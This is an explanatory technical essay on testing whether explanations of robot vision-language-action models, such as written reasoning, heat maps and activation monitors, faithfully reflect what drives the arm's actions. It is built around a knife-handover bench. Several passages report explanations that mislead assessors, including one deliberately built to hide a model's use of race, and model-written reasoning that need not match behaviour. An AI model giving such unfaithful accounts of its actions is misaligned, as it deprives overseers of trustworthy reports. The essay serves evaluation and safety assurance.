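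Their model instead generates up to two vectors, which they call thoughts, and compresses each into a code of 128 numbers without ever turning it into words. The part of the model that produces the movement then uses these codes with the images and the instruction. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the right movement from the same codes, which discourages the model from developing a code that only it can use. The paper calls the result "verifiable" because another network can use the codes, but this does not mean that a person can check them.

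The gains are largest where VLAs tend to be weak. When the researchers moved the objects in simulated tasks, average success was 39.3%, up from 26.8% with π0.5. When they changed the goal, it was 37.1%, up from 24.8%. They also report that average success on the parts of each task rose by 40.4% on a two-armed robot, with only ten trials of each task, and by 26.3% on a mobile robot.

An engineer can still learn something from the codes. In one trial, a person threw the target socks from the robot's left to its right while the robot was reaching for them. On a plot, the codes moved towards the region they normally occupied when the socks started on the right. But to read "the socks are on the right" from such a plot, an engineer needs the same labelled recordings and interventions as for any other internal representation.

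How much a factory loses by choosing a model that writes no reasoning depends on how much the text influenced the movement. If correcting the text barely changes the movement, as with the grip claims of DeepThinkVLA, removing it mainly removes a source of false reassurance. With a model like Alpamayo 1.5, it would remove a working means of correction. Either way, a safety case that cites the written reasoning can't use that evidence for a model that writes none. Wu, Matsushima and Ota cite another 2026 model whose hidden plans are described as "verbalizable". Text recovered from those plans would need the same tests as text that the model writes before it acts.

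### Testing one line at the handover bench

Suppose the handover arm has picked up the knife and writes, "Her hand is open, so turn the handle towards her." The line contains a claim about the scene, a reason and an announced movement.

To test the claim about the scene, the engineer collects recordings of open and closed hands, with different gloves and lighting, and has people label them without seeing what the model wrote. The recordings must include many closed hands, or a model that always writes "her hand is open" could pass.

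To test the line's influence, the engineer needs a blunt copy of the knife and a dummy hand. He freezes the images and the instruction as they were when the model finished the line, and replaces the line with "Her hand is closed, so wait." If the arm still comes forward, the stated condition has little influence on it. In a separate run, he changes only "handle" to "blade". If the arm still offers the handle, that word doesn't control the turn. He also reinserts the original line the same way, to check that inserting a line doesn't itself change anything. If the VLA uses flow matching, he keeps the starting noise the same in every run.

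The third test compares the announced movement with the real one. A motion-tracking system measures the angle between the handle and the dummy hand throughout the approach, so the test also detects a blade that points at the hand halfway through the turn. The engineer needs only limits on the angle and on the distance between blade and skin, not a language model.

The right repair depends on the result. If the arm often misreads the hand, the factory can add a sensor that detects whether the hand is open. If the arm states the right turn but carries it out badly, the factory can use a preset grip and a fixed handover movement for the knife. If the line doesn't affect what the arm does, better wording won't help, and the factory should take the reason off the worker's screen.

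## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

The engineer could test the arm's line about the open hand because it implied a prediction: if the stated condition changes, so should the movement. A heat map, a label on an SAE feature and a hunch about shiny blades imply predictions too, so the engineer can test all of them in the same way:

1. Write down which changes should alter the movement if the explanation is right, and which should make no difference.
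2. Choose a measurement that matters for the hazard, such as the angle between the blade and a dummy hand, and decide how large a difference counts.
3. Make one change at a time, and keep the model's random starting noise the same.
4. Put a meaningless explanation, such as a random heat map, through the same test.
5. Let the arm carry out whole handovers with the changes in place.
6. Count the wrong predictions on scenes that played no part in developing the explanation.

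Most published tests cover only part of this procedure, and researchers designed many of them for a single kind of explanation, input attribution.

### Input attribution

An input attribution method gives each part of the input, such as an image patch or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The scores depend on a reference input that stands for "nothing there". Suppose the VLA turns the gripper by 100° in the real scene and by 10° when the bench is empty. Many methods divide up the difference, so that

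φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′) = 90°

where f is the angle, x the real input, x′ the reference and φᵢ the score of part i. The blade might get 60°, the worker's hand 20° and the word "knife" 10°. With a blurred picture as the reference, the same method could give different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on choices of this kind, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

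Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed an attribution method for robots and tried it on π0.5. Their software blurs a random selection of image patches, records how much the predicted action changes, and repeats this 100 times. The score of patch i is

scoreᵢ = Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖âₖ − a‖² / (N(1 − p))

Here a is the original action, âₖ is the action in round k, and mᵢₖ is 0 if round k blurs the patch and 1 if it doesn't. N is the number of rounds, and p is the probability of leaving a patch unblurred. The score is roughly the average squared change in the action when the patch is blurred.

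The team then calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches lay on parts of the scene that shouldn't matter, such as the wall. Across 41 simulated tasks, this "nuisance mass ratio" had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so the robot tended to fail more on tasks where its actions depended more on the background. That correlation is the strongest of five, each using a different cut-off for "highest-scoring". The robot had trained on 18 of the tasks and succeeded at those 59% of the time, compared with 24% for the 23 new ones. Unfamiliarity could raise both the ratio and the failure rate, so the correlation doesn't establish that attention to the background caused the failures.

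At the handover bench, someone would also have to decide which patches are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues count reflections as a nuisance, but a glint may be how the VLA recognises a blade. They also warn that the score assumes one main course of action in each scene. If the VLA presents the handle in half of its samples and the blade in the other half, the squared difference may not show which of the two a patch makes more likely.

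### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, software replaces the highest-scoring parts of the image first and records how quickly the output changes. In an insertion test, it starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve,

area = (1/K) Σₖ f(x₍ₖ₎)

where x₍ₖ₎ is the image after k of the K steps and f is the model's probability for its original answer. A good set of scores gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for an image classifier, compared with 0.211 when the software removed pixels in random order. The insertion areas were 0.888 and 0.605.

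A pass shows that the high-scoring parts affect the output more than randomly chosen parts do. But a blurred or grey patch may affect the model simply because it looks strange. *See like a Robot* (2026) includes a control for this, using a robot model that receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel. Masking the target object and the robot lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks more than masking an irrelevant area of the same size, which left success at 51.5%, or the same number of scattered pixels, which left it at 52.5%. General damage to the input therefore can't account for the whole effect.

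Deletion and insertion scores can also favour different methods. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which studies models that outline objects in images, found that insertion tended to favour broad heat maps. A supplier who reports only one of the two scores may have chosen the more favourable one.

### Changing one cause at a time

A counterfactual intervention makes a specific, realistic change. In the matt-blade test, M is the angle between the blade and the dummy hand, and the effect is M(changed scene) − M(original scene), as in activation patching. A clear effect shows that the change matters in that scene. However, a matt blade may also remove a reflection from the bench, and the reflection could be the real cause. The engineer can check by leaving the shiny blade in place and covering the reflection.

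As with switching off an SAE feature, a result of zero may only mean that the model has a second source for the same information, such as the knife's handle. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured this kind of redundancy in OpenVLA-OFT. They divided each simulated task into stages and replaced the robot's inputs (two cameras, its own joint and gripper readings, and the instruction) during selected stages. For two inputs from different stages, they averaged

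interaction = V(both) − V(first only) − V(second only) + V(neither)

over many combinations of the other inputs, where V is the success rate with the named inputs intact. About 31% of the pairs had a negative value, which suggests that one input can partly stand in for the other. The engineer should therefore change suspected causes together as well as separately.

### Checking against a randomised model

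Some heat maps look sensible because they trace the outlines of objects, which an edge detector could do without any access to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for this. The tester replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the deepest, and computes the heat map again each time. One way to compare the old scores φ with the new scores ψ is cosine similarity,

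cos(φ, ψ) = φ·ψ / (‖φ‖‖ψ‖)

which is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

A map that changes after randomisation depends on the learned numbers, but it may still point to the wrong patches. Whether a map appears to change also depends on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps with only positive scores tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight, so the tester should also compare the top patches.

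### Stability under small changes

If a little camera noise doesn't change the movement, it shouldn't change the explanation much either. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to irrelevant parts of the image and calculating the cosine similarity of the scores. In a separate test of fidelity, they altered the texture or shape of irrelevant regions, or covered them with patches, and checked whether the scores changed more in episodes where the action changed more. They compared their masking score with two simpler scores, the attention weight the transformer gives each image patch and the length of each image patch's vector.

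| Scoring method | Similarity after noise | Correlation between changes in scores and in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Masking score | 0.995 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.959 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Vector length | 0.999 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

The most stable method had the weakest connection to the robot's actions. This is unsurprising, since a heat map that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless. The noise test used the 200 episodes in which noise affected the action least, so the similarities may be lower in other episodes. The correlations somewhat favour the masking score, because it itself measures changes in the action.

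An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful. If a slight change in lighting makes the arm present the blade instead of the handle, a faithful explanation should change too.

### Agreement between methods

An engineer might trust an explanation more if a second method gives the same answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measure agreement between explanations A and B as

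agreement = (number of features in the top k of both A and B) / k

If two explanation methods each pick ten patches and share seven, their agreement is 0.7. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that people settled disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

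Agreement between two explanation methods is weak evidence that either is faithful, because both can share a fault, such as a tendency to highlight edges. Developers can also train for agreement, as they can for consistent written reasoning. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as adjustable. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, since one may compare the scene with an empty bench and the other with a blurred picture. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a certain small set of reasonable conditions at once, and conclude from it that some disagreement is unavoidable. The engineer can resolve a disagreement about the knife by making a change for which the two explanations predict different movements.

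### One altered frame changes every later one

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a robot's movement affects what its cameras record next. If an engineer blurs a knife in one frame and the gripper moves 1 cm further left, the next image will differ too. After a few seconds, the altered run and the original have little in common, and the engineer can't tell which differences came directly from the blur.

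An evaluator can use a recording to start every comparison from the same state. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) saves the inputs from one successful run at every point where the robot plans its next movements, then changes only the instruction at each point. The masking test by Zhang and colleagues also works offline. This approach isolates the immediate effect of a change, but does not show what happens when small errors build up.

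Kim and Park instead replaced the simulated robot's inputs and ran it to the end of each task. For pairs of inputs that seemed redundant, replacing the earlier one moved the arm an average of 2.4 cm from its original path at first and 10.5 cm later. They also ranked the inputs by their importance to final success and checked the ranking with a deletion test, in which a higher score means the robot lost more of its success. Their ranking scored 0.810, compared with 0.670 for a ranking by immediate change in the action and 0.278 for a random one. A simpler method that replaced one input at a time scored 0.780, which is not clearly worse. The rankings stayed fairly similar across four ways of replacing the inputs, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

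These results come from one model in simulation, and the method needs many runs. A task with five stages and four inputs has 20 stage-input pairs. The team restored these one by one in 128 random orders, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for each way of replacing the inputs. At one run a minute, this would take about 45 hours on a real arm.

The engineer should judge each handover by the blade's angle and its distance from the hand, because a large change in the arm's path may be harmless. In 62.5% of cases in Kim and Park's redundant group, later inputs helped rescue the task without bringing the arm back to its original path. The dummy hand should follow the same script every time, because a real worker would react to the altered movement and add another difference between the runs.

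### How a high-fidelity explanation can mislead

Many papers use "fidelity" in a narrower sense than faithfulness to the cause of an output. They build a simple model E to explain a complex model B, and define

fidelity = 1 − (average error when E predicts the output of B)

For yes-or-no answers, fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation and the complex model agree. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves Rudin's point about COMPAS, that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. In the paper's example, two features always have the same value. The complex model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so their answers always match. At the pump factory, if every knife has a red handle, "the arm turns red tools round" and "the arm turns blades round" fit the recordings equally well. The engineer needs a knife with a blue handle to tell which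 is right.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such an explanation affects people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model trusted it. One explanation had a fidelity of 98.2% but left out race and gender, and 88% of the students who saw it trusted the model. Another had almost the same fidelity, 98.9%, but included race and gender, and 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model.

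The groups averaged about ten people, and the researchers had designed the explanations to mislead, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens by accident. They do show that a high-fidelity explanation can still mislead an assessor, even one who knows the subject. Ward and Habli draw on this work in their assurance pattern and list three problems with explanations optimised for fidelity: they don't capture causes, several different explanations can fit equally well, and small changes in the input can alter them greatly. Interventions address the first problem directly and can help with the second if the engineer thinks of the right alternative to test.

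### How many trials are enough

Suppose the engineer claims that the arm presents the handle whenever the wrist camera has a clear view of the blade. Each trial is a new handover that meets this condition, and a miss is a handover in which the arm presents the blade anyway. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, and explains the 3/n rule used for the knife requirement:

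q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or 500 hours at one trial a minute. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every miss will eventually get 300 trials in a row without one, even from a fairly bad explanation.

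The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 frames from one handover are close to a single trial. Suppose the tester uses 30 knives, ten times each. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per knife and ρ is how similar the results for one knife tend to be, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the bound rises to about 5%. If every knife gives the same result each time, they are worth 30, and the bound is nearly 10%. A run with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the tester should assume a high value or use more knives. Kim and Park deal with the same problem by treating each of their 30 tasks, not each run, as one unit in their statistics.

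Rerunning a scene with new random noise provides less information than testing a new one, but it is still useful. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that success rates for GR00T N1.5 on the same scenes fluctuated by 2 to 3% because of the model's own randomness. A difference of that size between two versions of the arm's model may therefore be due to randomness alone.

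The bound also applies only to scenes like those in the test. If low sun falls on the blade in one handover out of 100, a random sample of 300 will contain about three such cases. Three trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. The engineer therefore needs both a random sample of normal work, to support a claim about the overall rate, and a set of deliberately difficult scenes, to help find faults. If the safety case makes a separate claim about low sun, that condition needs its own 300 trials.

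### Why most warnings would be false

The factory might also turn an explanation into a warning, for example by flagging any handover in which the VLA's movement depends heavily on the background. The masking score takes about 5 seconds to compute, so it would suit a review of recorded handovers better than a live alarm. Whatever the method, the share of warnings that are right is

share right = s·h / (s·h + f·(1 − h))

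where h is the share of handovers that are hazardous, s the share of hazards that the warning catches, and f the share of safe handovers that it flags by mistake.

We assumed earlier that one handover in 1,000 is hazardous and that the activation monitor's warning catches 90% of those. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be correct. A supplier could test the same system on 50 hazardous and 50 safe handovers and truthfully report that about 95% of its warnings were correct. The assessor should therefore ask for the detection rate (s) and the false-alarm rate (f) separately, then use the hazard rate at the bench to calculate the share of warnings that would be correct there.

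The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the warnings to be right. Showing this would take more than 3,300 independent safe handovers without a false alarm. A lower standard may be enough for reviewing recordings, because an engineer can look through 57 flagged clips to find one real hazard.

### Choosing a threshold

Neither researchers nor the standards bodies have agreed on a threshold for faithfulness. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, who surveyed experts on AI in healthcare, write in *Explainable AI* (2024) that the field lacks formal measures for evaluating explanations.

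A general threshold for the published scores would not help much, because nobody can convert a correlation of 0.78 or a deletion area of 0.081 into a number of cut hands. The scores are useful for rejecting explanations that do no better than a random heat map, or that stay the same when the model is randomised. For the remaining explanations, the manufacturer can derive a limit on wrong predictions from the tolerable injury rate, as in the requirement for the knife. It should write down the limit, the scenes and the scoring method before the test, so that nobody can choose the most favourable of five cut-offs afterwards.

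## Testing whether people make better safety decisions with an explanation

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still be useless to the person who receives it, for example because it comes too late. To find out whether it helps, the manufacturer has to compare the decisions people make with and without it, including when the robot is making a mistake.

### What to measure

The measure depends on the decision each person has to make. Staged incidents with planted causes already provide one for accident investigators.

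| Audience | Task in the test | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Study a model with planted faults | Faults found in a fixed time; failures predicted on unseen scenes |
| Worker | Accept or refuse handovers, some of them faulty | Correct action before the deadline; workload; reliance on good and bad handovers |
| Assessor | Judge safety claims, some with hidden flaws | Agreement with other assessors; flawed claims rejected |

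An engineer's predictions have to beat a simple guess, such as answering "handle" every time. A test can also measure the repair that follows. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways of preparing people to correct a real robot arm: giving them no guidance, having them watch the robot attempt the task, and giving them a sentence that names the feature the robot is uncertain about. It judges the explanation by whether people's demonstrations bring the robot's learned goal closer to the intended one.

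For a worker, appropriate reliance means taking good handovers and refusing bad ones. Someone who refuses everything catches every fault, so the detection rate means little without the rate of false rejections. A standard way to combine them is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose workers without an explanation refuse 60% of faulty handovers and 10% of good ones, and workers with an explanation refuse 80% and 25%. The values of d′ are 1.53 and 1.52, so the explanation has made people more suspicious but no better at telling good handovers from bad.

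Workload matters because the worker is also assembling a pump. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), people assembled a radio with a robot under two conditions and filled in questionnaires on workload, usability and fluency after each. One of the researchers labelled the failures from recordings. In a safety test, the labeller shouldn't know which condition a recording comes from. In the hardest part of *GAZELOAD A Multimodal Eye-Tracking Dataset for Mental Workload in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), faults occur at two robot benches at overlapping times, which imitates a busy factory better than a worker watching only one arm.

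For assessors, a common measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two assessors who each accept 90% of claims would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is only 0.44. They can also agree and be wrong, like the law students who mostly trusted a bail model because its explanation hid its use of race and gender. The test therefore needs to include some claims with flaws the organisers know about.

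### Why satisfaction and stated trust are weak measures

People can be equally satisfied with explanations of right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with a language model's answers. Adding an explanation raised the average rating for justification from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

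Stated trust can also change when the robot's reliability hasn't. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's facial expressions and sounds restored some of the trust it had lost through errors. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a self-driving car drove the same way in every condition, but people rated the driving worse when the car's explanations contained errors, and the average score for willingness to rely on the car fell from 3.65 to 1.60. They had some reason to react this way, since a car that misdescribes the road may also be misperceiving it. But the score doesn't show whether they would have taken over at the right moments.

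Questionnaires with many items also tend to produce some differences by chance. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares three conditions for a robot that explains its route. People rated one condition as more complete than another, and this difference remained narrowly significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). The differences in sufficient detail, dependability and appropriate information were not significant after the correction.

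### Controlled studies with robots

An early experiment shows how easily a study can miss over-reliance. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020), people made apple juice with a simulated robot in a video game. One group got explanations when the robot inferred that the person's plan differed from its own, a second got them after a period of inactivity, and a control group got none. The analysis covered 27 people.

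On the first order, the group with inferred timing finished faster than the control group (p = 0.044), but the overall difference between the three groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.152). The groups did not differ significantly on the second order. The researchers had dropped two people from the control group who never finished, which probably made that group look better than it was. People with the inferred timing rated the robot as more helpful. However, the software treated the robot's plan as always right, so following its advice could never be a mistake. A later experiment, *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023), included robot failures and varied how the robot explained them.

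*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to the handover bench. In it, 33 people, mostly students and researchers, told a two-armed robot to put a bottle or can on a plate, and were asked to say "stop" if it made a mistake. A language model planned the robot's actions, and in two-thirds of the trials the researchers had prompted it to choose the wrong object or plate. The robot always turned its head and its on-screen eyes towards its target. Every participant tried two conditions, and in one of them the eyes also showed a mirror image of the target.

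| Mistake | Mean time to "stop", plain eyes | Mean time to "stop", mirrored target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.8 s | 14.6 s |

These differences are about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Ratings of how well people could follow the robot's information processing rose by about 1.4 standard deviations, so their sense of understanding improved much more than their performance. The paper doesn't report how many mistakes people missed or how often they stopped a correct action. The measured times also end when the person spoke, but the robot put down whatever it was holding before it halted.

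In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed online participants videos of robots attempting 16 household tasks. The robots failed as often as in the original evaluations. Before each video, people saw some combination of an estimated success rate, a description of a likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task. The analysis covered 101 people. Between 63% and 84% of them called each type of information useful, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved how often they correctly predicted whether the robot would fail, to 61.9%.

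The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The comparison is rough because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Descriptions of failures may help people prepare for a particular accident, such as a dropped vase, but scoring predictions of success or failure can't measure that benefit.

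None of these experiments tested explanations taken from a VLA's internal activity or its written reasoning.

### When explanations make people follow a wrong answer

The question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that people over-rely on language-model explanations. It varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, links to web sources, or both.

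| Added to the model's answer | People who gave the same answer when it was correct | People who gave the same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, whereas sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers looked unusually plausible. The percentages would probably be lower for easier judgements. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

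Visible contradictions also reduced over-reliance. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these arose naturally, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

For a worker at the bench, the equivalent of a source is something she can check herself. A live close-up of the knife in the gripper might protect her better than a sentence saying the handle is towards her. The target mirrored in the robot's eyes works similarly, because people can compare it with what they asked for.

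Experience with AI can change which explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people without AI experience to the wrong choice in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. For the experienced group, bar charts were the most misleading, at 59.0% of cases. A factory that tests displays on robotics researchers could therefore choose the wrong one for its assembly workers.

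Many participants in *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) were still likely to follow a care robot's recommendation when they suspected a malfunction. A test at the bench should therefore record whether the worker withdraws her hand, not just whether she says she noticed a problem.

### Safety engineers and certifiers

None of these experiments included robot safety engineers or certifiers, so it remains open whether explanations improve their decisions. The closest work is in medicine. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the UK medicines regulator held with regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The regulators wanted to know which features drive a model's predictions in general and showed little interest in explanations of single cases. The clinicians valued explanations of single cases but were slow to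 interpret the charts, although the data scientists had thought the charts were simple.

In a pilot, eight other clinicians judged the heart-attack risk of ten synthetic patients, then saw a model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. In five of the six cases where they disagreed with the model, they changed their diagnosis to match it. Their accuracy improved overall, but in one case they adopted the model's mistake of rating a high-risk patient as low-risk, even though they had first judged the patient themselves. All eight said the explanations boosted their confidence. The pilot can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because nobody saw the prediction alone.

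The regulators discussed explanations but made no approval decisions that could be scored. A manufacturer or test laboratory could score such decisions for robots by planting flaws in a safety case and giving it to two groups of assessors, one with the explanation evidence and one without. One flaw might be a claim about blades based on tests in which every knife had a red handle, so the robot may have been responding to the handle instead of the blade.

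### Signals for acting, explanations for understanding

A gripper moving at 250 mm/s covers the last 15 cm to the worker's palm in 0.6 seconds, which is too little time for her to read a warning and move her hand. She needs a light or sound that means only "keep your hand back" and that she has practised responding to.

People had to interpret the robot's mirrored eyes for themselves. Most seemed to notice early that the robot was looking at the wrong plate, but they waited for the arm to move before saying "stop". A few stopped it about ten seconds sooner. Krüger and colleagues suggest that people hesitated because eyes show where a robot is looking but not why. They expect more early stops with practice, which a longer trial could test.

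The choice between light and sound also needs testing under pressure. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) provides a useful design, in which 84 participants worked in small teams on time-critical tasks. In one condition, the robot guided a search with lights and gave medication reminders by speech. In another, it swapped the two. There was also a control condition.

A sentence that names the item and which end will come first can be useful while the arm is still at the tray, several seconds before the handover. Once the arm is at rest, the worker can ask why it stopped, as in the dialogue system for the safety controller. It is fair to judge the answer by whether she can predict what the arm will do next time, and a light by whether her hand is clear in time.

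### A test for the handover arm

Suppose the factory wants to know whether a line of text helps workers refuse bad handovers. Two groups of workers use the arm with its usual "Take it" and "Wait" signals, and one group also sees a line such as "Knife, handle towards you" while the arm is still at the tray. Each worker is in only one group, because someone who had learned from the text which faults to look for would still remember them after it was removed.

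Each worker assembles pump housings while the robot offers her 32 items, 24 correctly and eight with a seeded fault, such as a blunt copy of a knife arriving blade first or a file instead of a screwdriver. The text is true and reveals the fault in four of the faulty handovers, but is false and hides it in the other four. The worker refuses an item by pressing a pedal. Refusing a faulty handover counts as a detection only if she presses the pedal and keeps her hand back before the item reaches the handover point. Refusing a correct handover counts as a false rejection.

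The number of workers needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' detection rates, m is the number of scenes of one kind per worker, and ρ is how similar one worker's results tend to be to one another. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding a real one. We assume that workers without text refuse 60% of faulty handovers and that ρ is 0.3.

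| Difference to detect | Workers per group |
|---|---|
| True text raises detection from 60% to 80% | 38 |
| False text lowers detection from 60% to 40% | 45 |
| True text raises detection from 60% to 70% | 168 |

With 90 workers, the factory could detect either of the 20-point differences. If workers in both groups refuse 10% of good handovers, 90 workers should also be enough to rule out a 10-point rise in false rejections. The factory should first check the assumed values in a pilot, especially ρ.

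The test will probably overstate how well people detect faults, because a worker who sees a fault in one of every four handovers will be more alert than one who sees a fault in one of every thousand. The factory can reduce this problem by starting with a long run of correct handovers and separately analysing how each worker responds to the first fault. With 45 workers per group, that analysis could reliably detect only differences between groups of nearly 30 percentage points or more.

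The results also affect the knife requirement, which was based on the worker avoiding nine out of ten badly presented blades. If she avoids only six, the permitted rate falls to one blade-first handover in 8,000, and the test lengthens to 24,000 handovers without a failure.

Suppose detection turns out to be 60% without text, 80% with true text and 40% with false text. If u is the share of faulty handovers in which the text is false, detection with text is

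0.8(1 − u) + 0.4u = 0.8 − 0.4u

so the text helps only if u is below one half. A low error rate across all handovers doesn't guarantee this. If the VLA mistakes the blade for the handle, it may offer the blade and write "handle towards you" for the same reason. Text that is right in 99% of all handovers could then be wrong in most of the dangerous ones, so the factory has to measure its accuracy on faulty handovers before showing it to workers.

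## Using explanations as evidence in the safety case

By this stage, the engineer at the pump factory may have found a feature that seems to respond to blades and measured how often his predictions about the arm are correct. These results become evidence only when he links each one to a specific claim in the safety case. The fullest published example of this comes from intensive care.

### The ventilator study

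*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case for a model that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator in the next hour. Staff who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the prediction be timely. The model uses 25 features from hospital records, including vital signs and ventilator settings.

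The team first had to justify using an opaque model. It compared six types of model by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who isn't. A score of 0.5 is chance. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, both of which people can often read directly. The team chose the network and relied on post-hoc explanations.

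This gap is much wider than the 1% that Rudin found between algorithms for the electricity grid, so the choice is defensible. But an assessor could ask how carefully the team tuned the alternatives, since a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.748, lower than a single tree. AUC-ROC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many patients would have the tube removed too early at the threshold a hospital would use.

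**Influential training cases** supported a claim about how the team trained the model. Some patients in the data had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and the team didn't know whether to include them. It trained one network with them and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator. To find out which training cases had misled the other network, the team estimated

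influence of case z = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error on a case, ∇L is how that error changes with the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving case z more weight in training would worsen the prediction for the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube again. Among the most influential patients of this kind, more had a harmful effect than a helpful one, so the team left them all out.

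This is reasonable evidence for a training decision, but it comes from one test patient. An assessor would also need to know what share of all the training patients had needed the tube again. If it was 20%, we would expect about three such patients among the 15 by chance alone.

Feature importance supported the claim that the model relies on medically valid factors. The team used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, and averaged the scores over the whole dataset. Sedation level scored highest, followed by oxygen concentration, ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. This ranking broadly matched the views of clinicians and a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators.

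The reference input set every feature to its lowest value in the dataset. This doesn't describe a realistic patient, and a different reference could have produced a different ranking. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model relies on other features.

**Counterfactuals** supported a claim of robustness. For one 78-year-old woman, the model's output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. Software searched for altered versions of her record that would reverse the prediction. It found three, and the smallest number of altered features was five. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for this patient, since no small error in her record would be enough. However, the search establishes only that

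smallest change that reverses the prediction ≤ smallest change found = 5

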